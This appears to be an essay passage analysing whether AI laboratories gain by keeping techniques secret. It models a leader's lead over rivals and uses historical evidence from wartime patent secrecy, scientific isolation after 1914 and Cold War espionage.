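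Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been kept secret for a long time, which Gross attributes to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Large firms suffered less, while firms outside the wartime research effort suffered more, perhaps because they had no government customer for inventions they could not sell elsewhere.

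These findings don't give a value for *s*, because the orders delayed patent rights as well as disclosure, and AI laboratories rely little on patents for their best techniques. A firm that files fewer patents may also be doing just as much research in secret. The loss of follow-on inventions is the more worrying result for AI, because it falls mostly on other companies and so won't appear in the accounts of the laboratory that keeps the secret.

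Secretive companies provide only weak evidence of how secrecy affects a lead. Apple long kept its AI researchers from publishing, and outsiders complained that this made it hard for the company to hire good ones. Apple began letting them publish in late 2016. This suggests that secrecy hurt recruitment, but it doesn't show how much it slowed Apple's research.

Automation might make secrecy easier by reducing the number of people who need access to secrets. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, Dean (2025) guesses that about 2,000 people at the leading American company would have access to its key recent secrets through 2026. Once AI systems did most of the research, the company could cut that to 200 and then to about 100. Dean also guesses that between 0.5% and 1% of people with this access would be spies or under coercion. If so, a group of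 100 would still have a 39% to 63% chance of including at least one such person, so even a cut of this size might not close the channel.

### How fast a rival moves on its own

We can infer almost nothing about *r* from the steady lag of recent years, because while copying works, a rival keeps pace with the leader whether its own research is excellent or poor. The pace of its own research becomes visible only after the channels close. Something similar happened to the world's scientists in 1914.

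The First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. Journals arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent work from the other side fell by about 85%. They also compared scientists whose fields had depended on that work, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had depended on research at home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'.

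Taken at face value, this puts *r* at about 0.7, where secrecy benefits the leader if it slows the leader by less than 30%. But papers are a crude measure of progress, though the scientists who were cut off also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations. The comparison also misses any slowdown that affected both groups equally. A university department in 1914 could not respond to isolation by hiring hundreds of people, as an AI company can.

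Iaria and colleagues also found that scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. If AI is similar, a leader might get most of the benefit of secrecy by guarding a few outstanding results while leaving the rest of its research fairly open.

Cold War espionage offers similar evidence. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without it, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and industries close to the West German technological frontier gained most.

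Spread over two decades, that is less than 1% a year, which is small compared with the advances at stake in AI. But East German factories may have had trouble using what the spies sent, while a capable AI laboratory could test a stolen technique within days. Chinese developers are also close to the frontier, where Glitz and Meyersson found stolen information most useful.

There is less evidence for AI itself. DeepSeek's inventions suggest that *r* is well above zero for the best Chinese laboratories. The academics who nearly matched AlphaFold 2 in seven months had DeepMind's outline to work from, so their speed shows how fast a rival can work with a demonstration and a hint.

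### Ninety per cent of full speed

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that better security is clearly worth some lost speed. If it slowed American laboratories by 10%, he says, the country would still keep 90% of its progress in techniques as an advantage over China, whereas it would keep none if everything leaked at once. He assumes the 10% for the sake of argument.

He is right if a rival copies everything immediately, because the lead is then zero and almost any slowdown is worth accepting. But the measured lags are not zero, so the choice is between a lead of about four months at full speed and the lead the formula gives under secrecy. With *s* at 0.9, secrecy gives a clearly longer lead at *r* = 0.7 and a shorter one at *r* = 0.95.

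He also hopes for a larger lead of one to two years, so that the United States could pause for safety at the critical moment, but this would be harder to achieve. Starting from a four-month lead, a leader at 90% speed would get one year ahead within two years only if *r* were below about 0.57. To get two years ahead in the same time, *r* would have to be about 0.07, meaning the rival's research had almost stopped.

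Opponents reply that secrecy also slows the leading country by ending the exchange between its laboratories. Even the strongest American developers learn from the others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a related case against merging all Western development into a single project. A merged project would have more compute, but it would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. Merging might also prompt China to speed up.

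Even without a merger, secrecy between laboratories could do similar damage, because each would have to discover for itself what the others already knew. If isolation slowed American laboratories as much as it slowed the biochemists, their pace would fall to 0.7, and security rules that slowed them by another 10% would bring it to 0.63. Over two years, their lead over a rival with a pace of 0.7 would then shrink from 4 months to 2.3.

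This is probably too gloomy. The leading laboratories had largely stopped publishing their best methods by 2024, so they have less exchange to lose. A government could also clear researchers at several companies to share results with one another. But the rival may benefit from its own openness. Dean expects Chinese companies to keep sharing techniques among themselves until they near the frontier, because followers gain more from sharing than they risk.

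Forethought adds, in favour of security, that the risk of theft makes a lead worth less than its length suggests. An eight-month lead with an even chance of being lost to theft is worth four months on average. A leader might therefore reasonably accept a somewhat shorter lead that it is more likely to keep.

### When secrecy starts

Secrecy can't undo the publication of the Transformer, the scaling laws or the basic recipe for reasoning models. It protects later discoveries, so its benefit builds up slowly. If the leader makes 0.9 months of progress each month and the rival makes 0.7, the lead grows by 0.2 months every month. At that rate, six months of secrecy adds just over one month to the lead, and doubling the lead from four months to eight takes 20 months.

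Even the 8.8-month lead after two years assumes that closing channels slows a rival immediately. A rival that already holds the newest techniques but hasn't yet trained a model with them would continue at full speed for about three months, which would reduce the lead to 7.9 months.

Security rules introduced suddenly would slow the leader more. If they halved its pace for the first six months, before it settled at 90% of normal, the lead would fall from 4 months to 2.8 and take another six months to recover. Two years after the rules began, it would be 6.4 months. Aschenbrenner uses this kind of reasoning to argue for tightening security early and in steps, since he expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually. But starting early means the leader works more slowly for longer, partly to guard techniques that go out of date within weeks.

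He would also start protecting techniques years before weights. A laboratory may discover a method today that it will use three years from now in a decisive model whose weights don't exist yet. Some information has already leaked. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers.

Dean expects weights to be protected before techniques, because techniques are much harder to guard. He estimates that raising the security of weights from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year of top-priority government effort, and he does not expect techniques to have the highest protection until 2028. In his scenario, the government steps in only after China has stolen the leading company's best model.
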